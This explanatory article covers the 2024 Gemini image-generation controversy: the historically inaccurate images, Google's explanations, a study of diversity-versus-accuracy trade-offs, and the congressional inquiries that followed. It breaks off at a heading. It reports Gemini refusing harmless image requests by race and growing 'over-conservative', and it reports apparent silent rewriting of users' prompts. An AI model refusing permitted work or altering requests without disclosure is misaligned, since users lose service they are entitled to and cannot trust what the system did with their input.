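# Political fallout from the 2024 Gemini image-generation controversy

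## What Gemini produced and how Google responded

In February 2024, Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, made pictures that gave historical figures the wrong race or sex. Users shared images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era Germany and of US Founding Fathers who were not white, and on 22 February Google stopped the app from generating images of people. Republicans called the pictures proof of political bias. The House Judiciary Committee demanded Google's internal records on Gemini, and a 2025 executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy used the episode as its first example. Much of that argument is about what Google intended, but the early technical record consists only of one blog post, one leaked staff memo, a few short statements, and what outsiders could work out by typing in prompts.

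In February 2024, Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, after the family of language models that run it. The disputed pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns text into images. When a user asked for a picture, the app sent a request to Imagen 2.

### The pictures and the pause

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot on 1 February 2024, the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature was free and worked in English in most countries. In the main announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" from a typed description and listed safeguards, including filters against pictures of named people and limits on violent or sexual content. The announcement did not mention the race or sex of the people pictured.

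Complaints started within days. *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of internet culture Know Your Meme, traces them to a Reddit post of 9 February. The poster had asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and received what looked to them like an Indian woman with dyed hair. The complaint reached a much larger audience on 19 February, when a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist" and attached the app's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women.

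Users then asked Gemini for historical figures. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) described one widely shared set of images, in which a request for a Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and a fourth man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. The account that posted the set also shared a Viking request that produced a non-white man and a Black woman, and a pope request that produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, in The Verge, showed that a request for a German soldier from 1943 produced images of apparently a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate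 until 1922.

Some of these examples are weaker than others. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but The Washington Post pointed out that several of the cardinals then thought likely to succeed Pope Francis were Black. "An American woman" could be of any race. The app also sometimes depicted white people. On 21 February Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers and got group portraits of almost exclusively white men, and shortly before the pause a Washington Post reporter got white people for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among other requests. The general claim that the app could not draw white people was therefore false, and nobody outside Google could say how often it went wrong.

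Gemini refused some requests for images of white people. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that the app produced a "glamour shot" of a couple when the user specified "Chinese", "Jewish" or "South African", but refused when the user asked for a white couple.

On 21 February, Google conceded "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" in a short statement on X. It called the app's wide range of people "generally a good thing" but said it was "missing the mark here". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduces a post by Jack Krawczyk, the app's product lead, in which he said Google would continue to reflect its worldwide users in open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical ones. Google announced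 the pause the next morning, 22 February. When AP reporters then asked the app for images of people, or just a big crowd, it replied that Google was working on the feature and expected it back soon.

### The two faults in Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the fullest public account a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. To follow it, readers need to know why a company would adjust an image generator in this way.

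An image generator learns from pictures and captions, mostly taken from the web. It tends to return whatever most often accompanies a word in that material, and the results can be more skewed than reality. The Washington Post had earlier found that Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, showed only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, though 63 percent of US food stamp recipients were white. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) described similar complaints in 2022 about OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which usually drew chief executives as white men. The usual remedy is diversity tuning, in which the developer adjusts the system to show people of varied race and sex when the user has not specified either. Raghavan defended this aim by saying that Google's customers live all over the world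 and that someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

The first fault was that Google applied this tuning too broadly. Raghavan wrote that it "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A prompt can state a person's race, as in Raghavan's own example of a white veterinarian with a dog, or imply it through the historical setting. A simple rule can handle the veterinarian by detecting the word "white". OpenAI's 2022 adjustment to DALL-E worked like this and applied only where the user had not specified race or gender. The same rule misses a medieval English king, because the prompt doesn't mention his race. The system needs some knowledge of history, and an instruction to use it, to handle that case.

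The second fault, according to Raghavan, was that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" over time, mistook harmless prompts for sensitive ones, and refused them. He summed up both faults as overcompensating in some cases and being "over-conservative" in others.

The prompt "a German soldier from 1943" shows both problems. It doesn't mention race or sex, so tuning based only on the wording handles it like a request for a dog walker and calls for a range of people. Imagen 2 then draws that range in German uniform, as in the pictures of a Black man and an Asian woman that Robertson's colleague received on the mobile app. If the app instead classes the prompt as sensitive, the user gets no picture, as happened to Robertson on a desktop computer. That refusal may have been deliberate, because a Nazi-era soldier is a sensitive subject and Google was already working on changes that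 day. The white couple is therefore a better example of what Raghavan described.

His explanation also fits this example least well. If the app had become too cautious about race in general, it should have refused the Chinese couple too. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted the app to refuse requests for any particular group, but he did not explain why it refused requests for one group more than others, or what had changed "over time" in a feature that was three weeks old. *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, an AP report carried by WSVN, called the post a "partial explanation", which seems fair.

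### Whether Google rewrote the prompts

The largest gap in Raghavan's explanation is what he meant by "tuned", which could refer to further training of a model, a written instruction, or a filter on finished pictures. He did not publish the instructions or any results from pre-launch tests. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to the newspaper. The system might add ethnic terms to the user's prompt without showing the user, so that "portrait of a chef" becomes a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might generate more pictures than it shows and rank those of people with darker skin higher.

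Most of the outside evidence favours the explanation that Gemini added words to users' requests. McKay reported in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that an AI specialist, Peter Gostev, had got the app to show its instructions about two weeks before the pause, and had seen it add different ethnicities to requests. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert such terms before the prompt reaches the image model. In a screenshot collected by Know Your Meme, a user had asked for the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, a real group of engineers. The app would not draw them, but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the visible request mentioned none. Chatbots' accounts of their own workings are often wrong, but that phrase is what one would expect if something had added words to the request.

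*Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) reports that ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, produced historically plausible images in response to a reporter's requests for people in medieval England. This also suggests that the problem was in the layer between the user and Imagen 2, though one reporter's attempts cannot rule out Mitchell's second possibility.

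The most detailed account of how Gemini altered image requests comes from Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, but it is also the hardest to rely on. The article, published online by Pirate Wires, was openly hostile and cited unnamed people close to the project. They described a smaller language model whose only job was to rewrite image requests. They said it would turn a request for a car mechanic into several, each specifying a different ethnicity, before passing them to the image model. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for later products, on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Its stated purpose is to add detail and improve quality, and the description does not cover what the Gemini app did in February 2024. Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* treated prompt rewriting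 as a possibility "we don't know for certain". It looks very likely, but Google's published explanation did not confirm it.

How Google tuned Gemini matters politically because, if the tuning was a written instruction, somebody wrote it and an investigator can ask for the text. A change made by training the model would leave much less for an investigator to read.

### A measurement of the same trade-off

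Meta's image tool drew the same complaint about the Founding Fathers, according to Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*. In July 2024, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, by Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much a diversity instruction reduces historical accuracy. They could not test Gemini because the pause was still in force, so they used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

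The researchers assembled 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on sex. Each case paired a group of participants in a historical event with a record from Wikipedia of who they were. The researchers asked each model for a picture of the group, first plainly and then with one of two added instructions, for example that the people should come "from diverse" racial groups. They then used software to sort the faces into seven racial categories and two sexes, and compared the results with the record.

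With plain prompts, DALL-E 3's pictures correctly showed the presence or absence of each racial group 64.9 percent of the time. Adding a diversity instruction lowered that figure to between 56 and 57 percent. The pictures from plain prompts showed about 1.3 more racial groups than the record supported, and the diversity instructions raised the excess to two or slightly more. Across the race cases, 54.7 percent of pictures became more diverse, and 63.8 percent of those also became less accurate.

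Wan and colleagues found an average increase of 181.66 percent in the gap between pictured and real diversity, and an 11.03 percent fall in accuracy. The first figure matches the average of DALL-E 3's four results, and most of it comes from sex, where the gap was initially so small that even a modest increase would be a large percentage. One row of the scores for sex is also identical for the two models, which looks like a copying error. The race results are safer to quote, but even there the plain prompts are not a neutral baseline because, as Ars Technica noted, OpenAI had already built some diversity instructions into DALL-E 3.

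The study also tested a fix. When a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added that to the prompt, DALL-E 3's accuracy on race rose to between 68 and 70 percent, better than with no diversity instruction at all. This is close to the step that was missing from Gemini by Raghavan's account. With such a check, the system can still vary the people it shows for generic prompts, such as a request for a dog walker, while following the historical record where there is one.

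### Pichai's memo

By the end of February, complaints had spread from Gemini's images to its text. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* described a widely shared answer that gave no verdict on whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Another answer appeared to equate Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff about "problematic text and image responses". Albergotti (2024) published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, and Google confirmed it was genuine.

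Pichai conceded that some of the app's responses had offended users and "shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, and more thorough evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He did not give dates or name anyone responsible.

In his post four days earlier, Raghavan called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong" and "inaccurate or even offensive", but he did not use the word "bias". He discussed only the image feature, distinguished the app from Search and from the underlying models, and would not promise that Gemini would never embarrass the company again. Pichai gave no cause in his memo, but he addressed a broader range of issues and held all of Google's products to the standard of "unbiased information". His memo was more useful than Raghavan's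 post to anyone who wanted to quote an admission from Google.

In his memo, Pichai attributed bias to the app's responses but did not specify its direction. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, reported that he had accused the company of openly favouring ethnic minorities, but the memo contains no such statement. Neither Pichai nor Raghavan conceded that anyone had meant to produce these results. Albergotti thought nobody had, and blamed a technical error in the software controls around the model.

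Fortune (2024) reported on 4 March that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had said the company "definitely messed up", mostly through a lack of thorough testing. Solana's unnamed sources claimed that the team had heard warnings about the problem before launch, which is hard to reconcile with Brin's account.

### The return of the feature, and the move to Congress

NPR reported in February that Google meant to relaunch within weeks, but the relaunch took six months. On 28 August 2024 Google announced that pictures of people would begin to return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first in English and for paying subscribers and business customers. The company still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes. People have since become an ordinary subject in the app, and Google's *Tips for getting the best image generation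 and editing* includes advice on keeping a person's likeness consistent between pictures.

Long before then the dispute had reached Congress, as Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* had predicted in the week of the pause. The House Judiciary Committee, which can investigate companies on matters involving the courts, civil liberties and competition law, first acted over the Gemini pictures in March 2024, with a letter requesting documents. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, has chaired the committee since 2023. A company can refuse such a request, bargain over it or send only some of the documents without breaking any law. A subpoena is a legal order, and a company that defies one risks a vote of contempt, which can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. Committees often start with a letter and keep the subpoena in reserve, so a letter carries some pressure even though it isn't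 legally binding.

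## The Republican accusation and the 2024 inquiry

Elon Musk had already called Gemini "woke" and "racist", Fortune reported, when elected Republicans took up the complaint. In a statement on X on 23 February 2024, the day after the pause, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called Google's AI system "racist, preposterously woke, Hamas-sympathizing", according to a Fox News story carried by Mammoth Times. Cotton wrote that Republican lawmakers would remember the episode the next time Google wanted help on antitrust, and that "the problem also lies at the White House". President Biden's administration had said that his October 2023 executive order on AI "advances equity and civil rights".

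Cotton accused Google's staff of building their politics into the product, said the product discriminated against white people, and claimed the Biden administration shared the blame. Each accusation needs different evidence. Cotton was fairly cautious about the White House. He mainly argued that federal control of AI "would be a disaster" because it would make every system as dishonest as Google's, which is more a warning about future rules than a claim about what caused the pictures.

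### Google's politics

JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio and later vice president, made the first accusation most forcefully. In a television interview on 3 March, quoted in Fox Business' *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle*, he called Google "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and said it forced left-wing bias on the country. He cited the release of Gemini as evidence and wanted the government to break up the company. He worried most about undecided voters who search for the presidential candidates just before an election.

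Vance had also called for a breakup in February, in a post that The Blaze quotes as "It's time to break Google up". CityBeat reported that he was resharing a claim that Google was "rigging" the 2024 election through left-leaning search results, not reacting to the pictures. His case against Google rested on search and market power, and Gemini gave him a new example. He had allies among Democrats on market power. He praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Senator Elizabeth Warren also wanted tougher antitrust enforcement. He expected to disagree with the left about information, and warned against responding to Google's influence with more censorship.

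Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further by alleging intent, writing in a post on 26 February that Google's AI "deliberately lies to conservatives" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2024). Two days later he called on Pichai to testify to Congress under oath. He also wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post, and to let Americans sue AI companies.

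Vance and Hawley inferred Google's motives from Gemini's output. The only evidence about a named employee came from old posts that users on X attributed to Jack Krawczyk, the app's product lead. In one, from 2018, the writer said that white privilege was real, and in another he described crying after voting for Biden and Kamala Harris. Fox News described the posts as alleged and said they predated Krawczyk's time at Google. Even if they are genuine, the posts are evidence only of a manager's opinions, not of how anyone configured Gemini.

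By Google's own account, part of the accusation is true, because people at the company chose diversity as a goal. Raghavan had said that the company tuned the feature to show a range of people. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the models, also describes guidelines for reducing bias by "providing content that reflects our global user base". The same report sets a goal of neutral answers based on consensus facts, and describes training the models not to take sides on subjects such as elections. Hawley's word "deliberately" requires further evidence that someone at Google wanted the false pictures, or knew about them and released the feature anyway.

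Vance next took a milder line, joining Senators Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and Mike Lee of Utah in a letter to Pichai on 3 June (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2024). The senators wrote only that the model "may be misrepresenting reality in certain contexts". They thanked Google for its "swift responses" on the pictures but complained that it had made no public statement about Gemini's text answers. They also asked whether Google had known of the problems before release, and what decisions had led to "diverse" founding fathers.

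The press release accompanying the letter, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), was much harsher. It described outputs that "intentionally disregard" historical facts, and Lummis said in it that she feared Google was cultivating Gemini "to tilt the political scales". It also claimed that requests for the Founding Fathers and other historical figures produced "exclusively" diverse images. Robertson's group portraits, in which the founders were almost entirely white, contradict that claim. Neither the letter nor the release blamed the White House.

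### Discrimination against white people

This accusation has better evidence because it concerns what the app did and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. According to Fox Business, Fox News Digital asked Gemini several times for a picture of a white person. Gemini refused, with the explanation that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". Together with Gemini's refusal to depict a white couple, which Engadget reported, this shows that the app sometimes treated requests differently when only the race was changed.

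Austin Knudsen, Montana's Republican attorney general, told Google in a letter of 28 February that its conduct appeared to implicate the state's consumer protection and human rights laws (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). Google had promised to strive for "high-quality and accurate" information. Knudsen argued that this promise could be deceptive if Google had designed Gemini to put politics ahead of accuracy, and that a general warning that the app might make mistakes would not excuse the deception. In a less direct argument about civil rights, he suggested that if Google had told employees to build a product that discriminated by race, it might have created a hostile workplace for them.

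Knudsen's questions were more useful than his legal theories, because complete answers would have settled most of the dispute. He asked whether Gemini added words to users' requests and, if so, how Google disclosed this. He also asked whether Google had first checked that its system was biased, whether any code blocked pictures of certain races, and which employees had made each choice. Finally, he requested all of Google's communications with the Biden administration about AI.

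### The White House

Knudsen also made a more detailed case against the Biden administration than Cotton had. He wrote that Vice President Harris met Pichai and three other chief executives in May 2023, and that the White House "then issued" its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint, a non-binding set of principles presented as protection against discrimination by algorithms, told developers to carry out "proactive equity assessments" for a list of groups, including Black, Latino and Asian American people, women, and members of religious minorities. Knudsen objected that the list left out white people, men and Jews, although religious minorities would normally include Jews.

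Knudsen then connected the list to Gemini. A screenshot posted on X showed a user asking for leprechauns and the app replying that it might add words such as "South Asian", "Black" or "non-binary" to a request. He thought this looked like a design choice in favour of the groups the White House had named.

The dates don't support his claim. The White House published the blueprint in October 2022, as the House Judiciary Committee's staff later noted, seven months before the meeting with Harris. Knudsen's own letter also quotes Ars Technica's report that in July 2022, three months before the blueprint, OpenAI had begun adding words such as "Black", "female" and "Asian" to image requests. A company could therefore adopt this technique without being influenced by the blueprint.

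Knudsen also argued that Gemini's outputs were "consistent with pressure from the Chinese government", because the chatbot had refused to provide information about the Tiananmen Square massacre and had doubted that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Consistency with pressure is weak evidence that anyone applied it, and by this standard he could blame both Washington and Beijing for Gemini's outputs.

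### Jordan's letter of 2 March 2024

On 2 March, Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Alphabet, Google's parent company, to ask whether the Biden administration had influenced Gemini. He demanded records by 16 March on how Gemini generated images and text, including any records that dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion. He also asked to interview Krawczyk and Jen Gennai. According to her speaker biography for re:publica (2024), a conference in Berlin, Gennai had founded Google's Responsible Innovation team, which worked with product teams to check that their products met the company's commitments on fairness, privacy and safety.

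Jordan said that a subpoena from February 2023 already covered Gemini. If he was right, Alphabet had a legal duty to produce the records without a new subpoena. But the committee had issued that subpoena a year before the image-generation feature existed, and for a different purpose. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024) describes the February 2023 subpoenas as seeking documents about technology companies' communications with the executive branch. The committee was investigating whether officials had coerced or colluded with companies to censor lawful speech.

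Messages between Google and the White House about Gemini fit that description, but Google's internal records on how Gemini should depict a pope fit it only if officials were involved. If Google acted on its staff's views without government pressure, its conduct fell outside the existing inquiry. This probably helps explain why Jordan concentrated on the Biden administration while most other Republicans were attacking Google's own politics.

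On 9 April Jordan sent further letters to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and to the attorney general and the FBI director, seeking records of the executive branch's recent dealings with technology companies. Two days later the committee interviewed a Google employee behind closed doors.

### The staff report of December 2024

The committee's staff published their conclusions on 18 December 2024 in a report on what they called AI censorship. They used the term for both the use of AI to suppress what people say, for instance by finding posts to remove, and government pressure on developers over what their models may say. The accusation about Gemini belongs to the second kind, since the concern was that officials had shaped the product's answers.

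The report found that Google's compliance with White House requests "may have caused" Gemini's inaccurate outputs. Republicans' public statements in February and March had been much less cautious.

The requests were the voluntary commitments, which Google (2023) says it joined in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external experts test their systems before release and to prioritize research on social risks, including harmful bias and discrimination, but the commitments did not cover which races to show in a picture.

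### Testing the causal claim

The staff's suggestion is right only if the White House asked for measures against bias, Google agreed, and Google then made a change to Gemini that it would not otherwise have made. That change must also have caused the image generator to overcorrect.

The request and the agreement are on record, and there is some evidence that the commitments affected Google's work on Gemini. *Gemini* says that Google chose outside groups to test its models partly for their expertise in areas drawn from the White House commitments, Biden's executive order, and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023. These areas included "representational and distributional harms", which covers stereotyping, and "Neutrality and Factuality".

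In testimony quoted in the notes to the staff report, the employee said that outside testing was the only practice in the commitments that Google did not already follow. If that is correct, Google's work on bias came before the commitments, and the White House added only the outside testing. A Google employee had a reason to play down the administration's influence, but older evidence supports the testimony. Gennai's biography says she co-wrote the company's AI Principles in 2017, when Donald Trump was president. One of those principles, as listed by Google, is to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias".

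This also makes the first and third accusations harder to argue together. The stronger the evidence that Google's staff wanted diverse pictures for their own reasons, the less the White House is needed to explain the pictures. Officials might still have encouraged a company that was already willing, but evidence of Google's own views doesn't show that they did.

The weakest part of the claim is the link between the outside testing and the pictures. The outside groups tested a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra, the largest language model in the family, while the standard app ran on the smaller Gemini Pro. The pictures came from Imagen 2. Google's own bias tests in *Gemini* covered how the models answered questions about text, images and video, but not pictures generated from written requests.

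Two points favour the committee. The commitments were not limited to language models, so Google may have arranged similar tests of Imagen 2. And if a language model rewrote users' requests, as seems very likely, a change to that model could have altered the pictures without any change to Imagen 2.

Even so, it is hard to see how outside testing would have caused this failure. Testers would have had to complain about stereotyped pictures, and Google would have had to overreact. That is possible, but testers checking factual accuracy could just as well have caught the pictures of 1943 German soldiers before launch. Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the failure mostly on too little testing.

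The timing also counts against the accusation, because OpenAI adopted its technique a year before any company signed the commitments. That weakens the case for a common cause in Washington, even though OpenAI and Meta also signed and Meta's image tool drew the same complaint about the Founding Fathers.

### Overcorrection as the rival explanation

The three companies did share a technical problem, because image models pick up stereotypes in training. Many commentators, even some who disliked the result, thought that Google had tried to correct this known fault and gone too far. The Week's *AI flubs* (2024) quotes Liz Wolfe of the libertarian magazine Reason, who accused Gemini of "comically woke bias" but described it as an apparent attempt to "correct against existing bias" in advance.

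Overcorrection explains more of the evidence than White House influence does. It fits OpenAI's change in 2022 and Raghavan's account of tuning that Google applied too broadly. Neither overcorrection nor Raghavan's post fully explains why Gemini refused to generate an image of a white couple. Overcorrection is also compatible with the complaint about Google's politics, because somebody had to decide which stereotypes to correct and how strongly.

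Google stayed close to this explanation in its replies, and neither Raghavan's post nor Pichai's memo mentioned the White House. At a later Senate Commerce Committee hearing, reported in Raw Story's *GOP sen loses it at Google exec*, Republican senator Eric Schmitt asked why Gemini had produced a Black George Washington. Markham Erickson, a Google executive, apologised, called it a mistake in "an early version of Gemini", and said Google had since set up internal processes to prevent a repeat. Schmitt replied that the company had not fixed the underlying problem.

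### The missing evidence

The most useful record would be the instruction or training change that made Gemini vary the people in its pictures, with its date, its author and the reasons given at the time. If Google wrote it before July 2023 and left it largely unchanged, the commitments did not cause the failure. If Google strengthened it after a White House request, and an internal message gave that request as the reason, the committee's accusation would be well supported. Reports from any outside tests of Imagen 2 and messages in which officials discussed image generation with Google would help show whether and how the commitments affected the pictures.

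The full testimony would also help, because it would show whether anyone asked the Google witness about Imagen 2. On 20 December, two days after the staff report, Jordan's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government released its final report. It ran to 17,019 pages, according to Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024). The subcommittee also published interview transcripts on a web page titled *Depositions and Transcribed Interviews of the Select Subcommittee*.

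## The 2025 subpoena to Alphabet and the separate letter on AI

A House committee's subpoena expires with the Congress that issued it, so Jordan's February 2023 subpoena lapsed when the Congress that published those reports ended on 3 January 2025. Jordan had argued that this subpoena already covered Gemini, but he now needed a new one to compel Alphabet to hand over anything.

He sent the company three demands in just over two weeks. Only the last concerned AI, and it was the only one Alphabet could legally ignore. Several news outlets wrongly reported it as a subpoena.

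| Date sent | Form | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Subpoena | Alphabet and seven other companies | Dealings with foreign governments over their speech rules |
| 6 March 2025 | Subpoena | Alphabet | Dealings with the Biden administration over content moderation |
| 13 March 2025 | Request letter | Alphabet and fifteen other companies | Dealings with the Biden administration over AI models |

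### The two subpoenas

The February subpoenas went to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025), published on 26 February, Jordan wanted each company's communications with foreign governments about complying with their "censorship laws" and court orders. The committee cited orders from Brazil and Australia that told X to remove posts worldwide. It also wanted to know whether the Biden administration had helped foreign governments limit what Americans could read. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jordan told the companies he needed the records to write new laws protecting American speech.

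A subpoena can be useful even when a company is willing to cooperate. The committee said the subpoenas would let the companies disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments", presumably because a company could tell a foreign regulator who objected that it was legally required to disclose them.

The 6 March subpoena went to Alphabet alone. Goba (2025) reported in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* that Jordan sought communications from or about the executive branch to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded with companies" to censor lawful speech. Jordan told Pichai that Congress might set new legal limits on how the executive branch works with technology companies. A Google spokesperson, José Castañeda, replied that the company would keep showing the committee "how we enforce our policies independently".

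Jordan's cover letter discussed YouTube and mentioned neither AI nor Gemini. In a passage quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, he wrote that the government had "successfully pressured YouTube" to censor lawful content, including some that did not break YouTube's rules.

The subpoena might still reach some records about Gemini. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Gets House GOP Subpoena on Alleged Censorship* (2025) quotes part of the request, which covers information about "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction" and gives a deadline of 28 March. A message from a White House official asking Google to stop Gemini from answering a question about an election would arguably fit. An internal Google note on how Gemini should draw Vikings would not, unless it also concerned the government. In a legal dispute, much would depend on the definitions in the subpoena's attached schedule, where a broad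 definition of "content" could include a chatbot's answers. The point remains open, but Jordan's separate request to Alphabet for AI records a week after the subpoena suggests a narrower reading, since that request would have been largely unnecessary if he had thought the subpoena already covered them.

### The letter on AI

On 13 March Jordan wrote to sixteen companies, including the main chatbot developers, such as Alphabet, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and firms that do not run speech platforms, such as Adobe and Nvidia. He asked for records from 1 January 2020, a year before Biden's presidency, to 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office. The period covers the launch of Gemini's image feature, the pause, and the return of pictures of people. Digital Policy Alert's *House Judiciary Committee announced investigation into Alphabet over government role* records the request to Alphabet, with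 the same subject and starting date.

According to AppleInsider's description of the copy sent to Apple, Jordan based his case on a series of public policies. He cited the voluntary commitments, which included a promise to reduce "harmful bias", and Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required some developers to share information about how they trained their models and directed the Justice Department to address algorithmic discrimination. He also cited agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. He objected to an April 2024 pledge to make American and European AI rules more compatible, which he saw as a way to "backdoor the EU's AI regulations into the United States".

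These policies show that the administration wanted developers to work on bias. None of them is a request to change a particular answer or picture, the kind of evidence the committee had been collecting about YouTube. Jordan was asking the companies for records that might include such requests.

He set a deadline of 27 March and asked for documents about the moderation or suppression of the "content, input, or output of an AI model". These included communications with the executive branch, with foreign governments working with it, and with other outside parties, as well as internal documents discussing any of them. AppleInsider thought this covered practically everything Apple had written about AI in five years. That reading seems too broad, because the internal documents had to concern the company's dealings with outsiders.

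Under this limit, if Google wrote an instruction to vary the people in pictures and never discussed it in connection with officials or other outsiders, the company could reasonably have left that instruction out of its response. Jordan's March 2024 request for records on how Gemini generated images would have covered it. The 2025 letter was better suited to obtaining an internal message that gave a White House request as the reason for a change. Any records showing that Google had acted on its own might never reach the committee.

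### How the letter became a subpoena in the press

Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* mistakenly reported that Jordan had "sent subpoenas to sixteen different tech companies". AppleInsider made the same mistake, calling Apple's letter a subpoena throughout its article.

The committee's release, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, instead states that Jordan "sent letters". MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) correctly reports that Jordan wrote to the companies, and the abstract of House's (2025) Bloomberg report, *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*, also describes letters.

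The House Judiciary Committee's index of its correspondence, *Letters*, also distinguishes the subpoena from the letter. The 6 March entry is "Chairman Jordan Subpoena to Alphabet", while the 13 March entry is "Chairman Jordan to Alphabet for information". None of the entries for the other fifteen companies uses the word "subpoena" either. The index omits at least one later subpoena, but here it agrees with the release.

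The two demands to Alphabet are easy to confuse because they came a week apart, had deadlines a day apart and shared much of their wording. Jordan also told the AI companies to preserve their records, which sounds like a legal order. Readers of the mistaken reports would have wrongly concluded that Alphabet had to produce its records on AI.

The index lists no subpoena letters following up on the sixteen AI letters, though Jordan has followed letters to other companies with subpoenas. In December 2025 he and two colleagues wrote to eight health insurers about suspected fraud, and the index lists a subpoena letter to each of them dated eight weeks later.

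On 5 November 2025, Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a different subject, seeking information on the company's dealings with foreign governments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Jordan was worried that rules against disinformation in the European Union, Britain and Brazil would limit what Americans could say on AI services.

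### Alphabet's letter of September 2025

Alphabet's lawyer, Daniel Donovan, wrote to the committee on 23 September 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* linked his letter to the 6 March subpoena, citing the committee. Donovan wrote that senior Biden officials had conducted "repeated and sustained outreach" and pressed the company about users' posts on COVID-19 that did not break its rules. He called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content.

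In the same passage, quoted in Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025), Donovan wrote that the company "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently". He did not concede Jordan's claim from March that the government had pressured YouTube successfully. Compliance Hub, a website that called the letter a "historic admission", concluded that the officials' outreach had led to censorship, but Donovan never wrote that.

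Donovan agreed to a change Jordan wanted, saying YouTube would let creators return if it had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in force. Donovan also promised that YouTube would not let outside fact-checkers label or act on content.

None of the passages these four outlets quoted mentions AI or Gemini. The closest is a general assurance, quoted by PPC Land, that bias towards a particular viewpoint does not fit the company's values or business interests. Donovan also said that Alphabet had given the committee more than 40 sets of documents and 20 interviews with executives during its investigations, but did not say in those passages whether any of the documents answered the letter on AI.

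The letter is therefore weak evidence about Gemini. Alphabet now agreed that officials had pressured it over COVID-19, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the administration would also pressure Google over AI. But Donovan said the company listened to the officials and kept making its own decisions. If Google treated requests about AI the same way, the White House did not cause the pictures.

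### Raskin's reply

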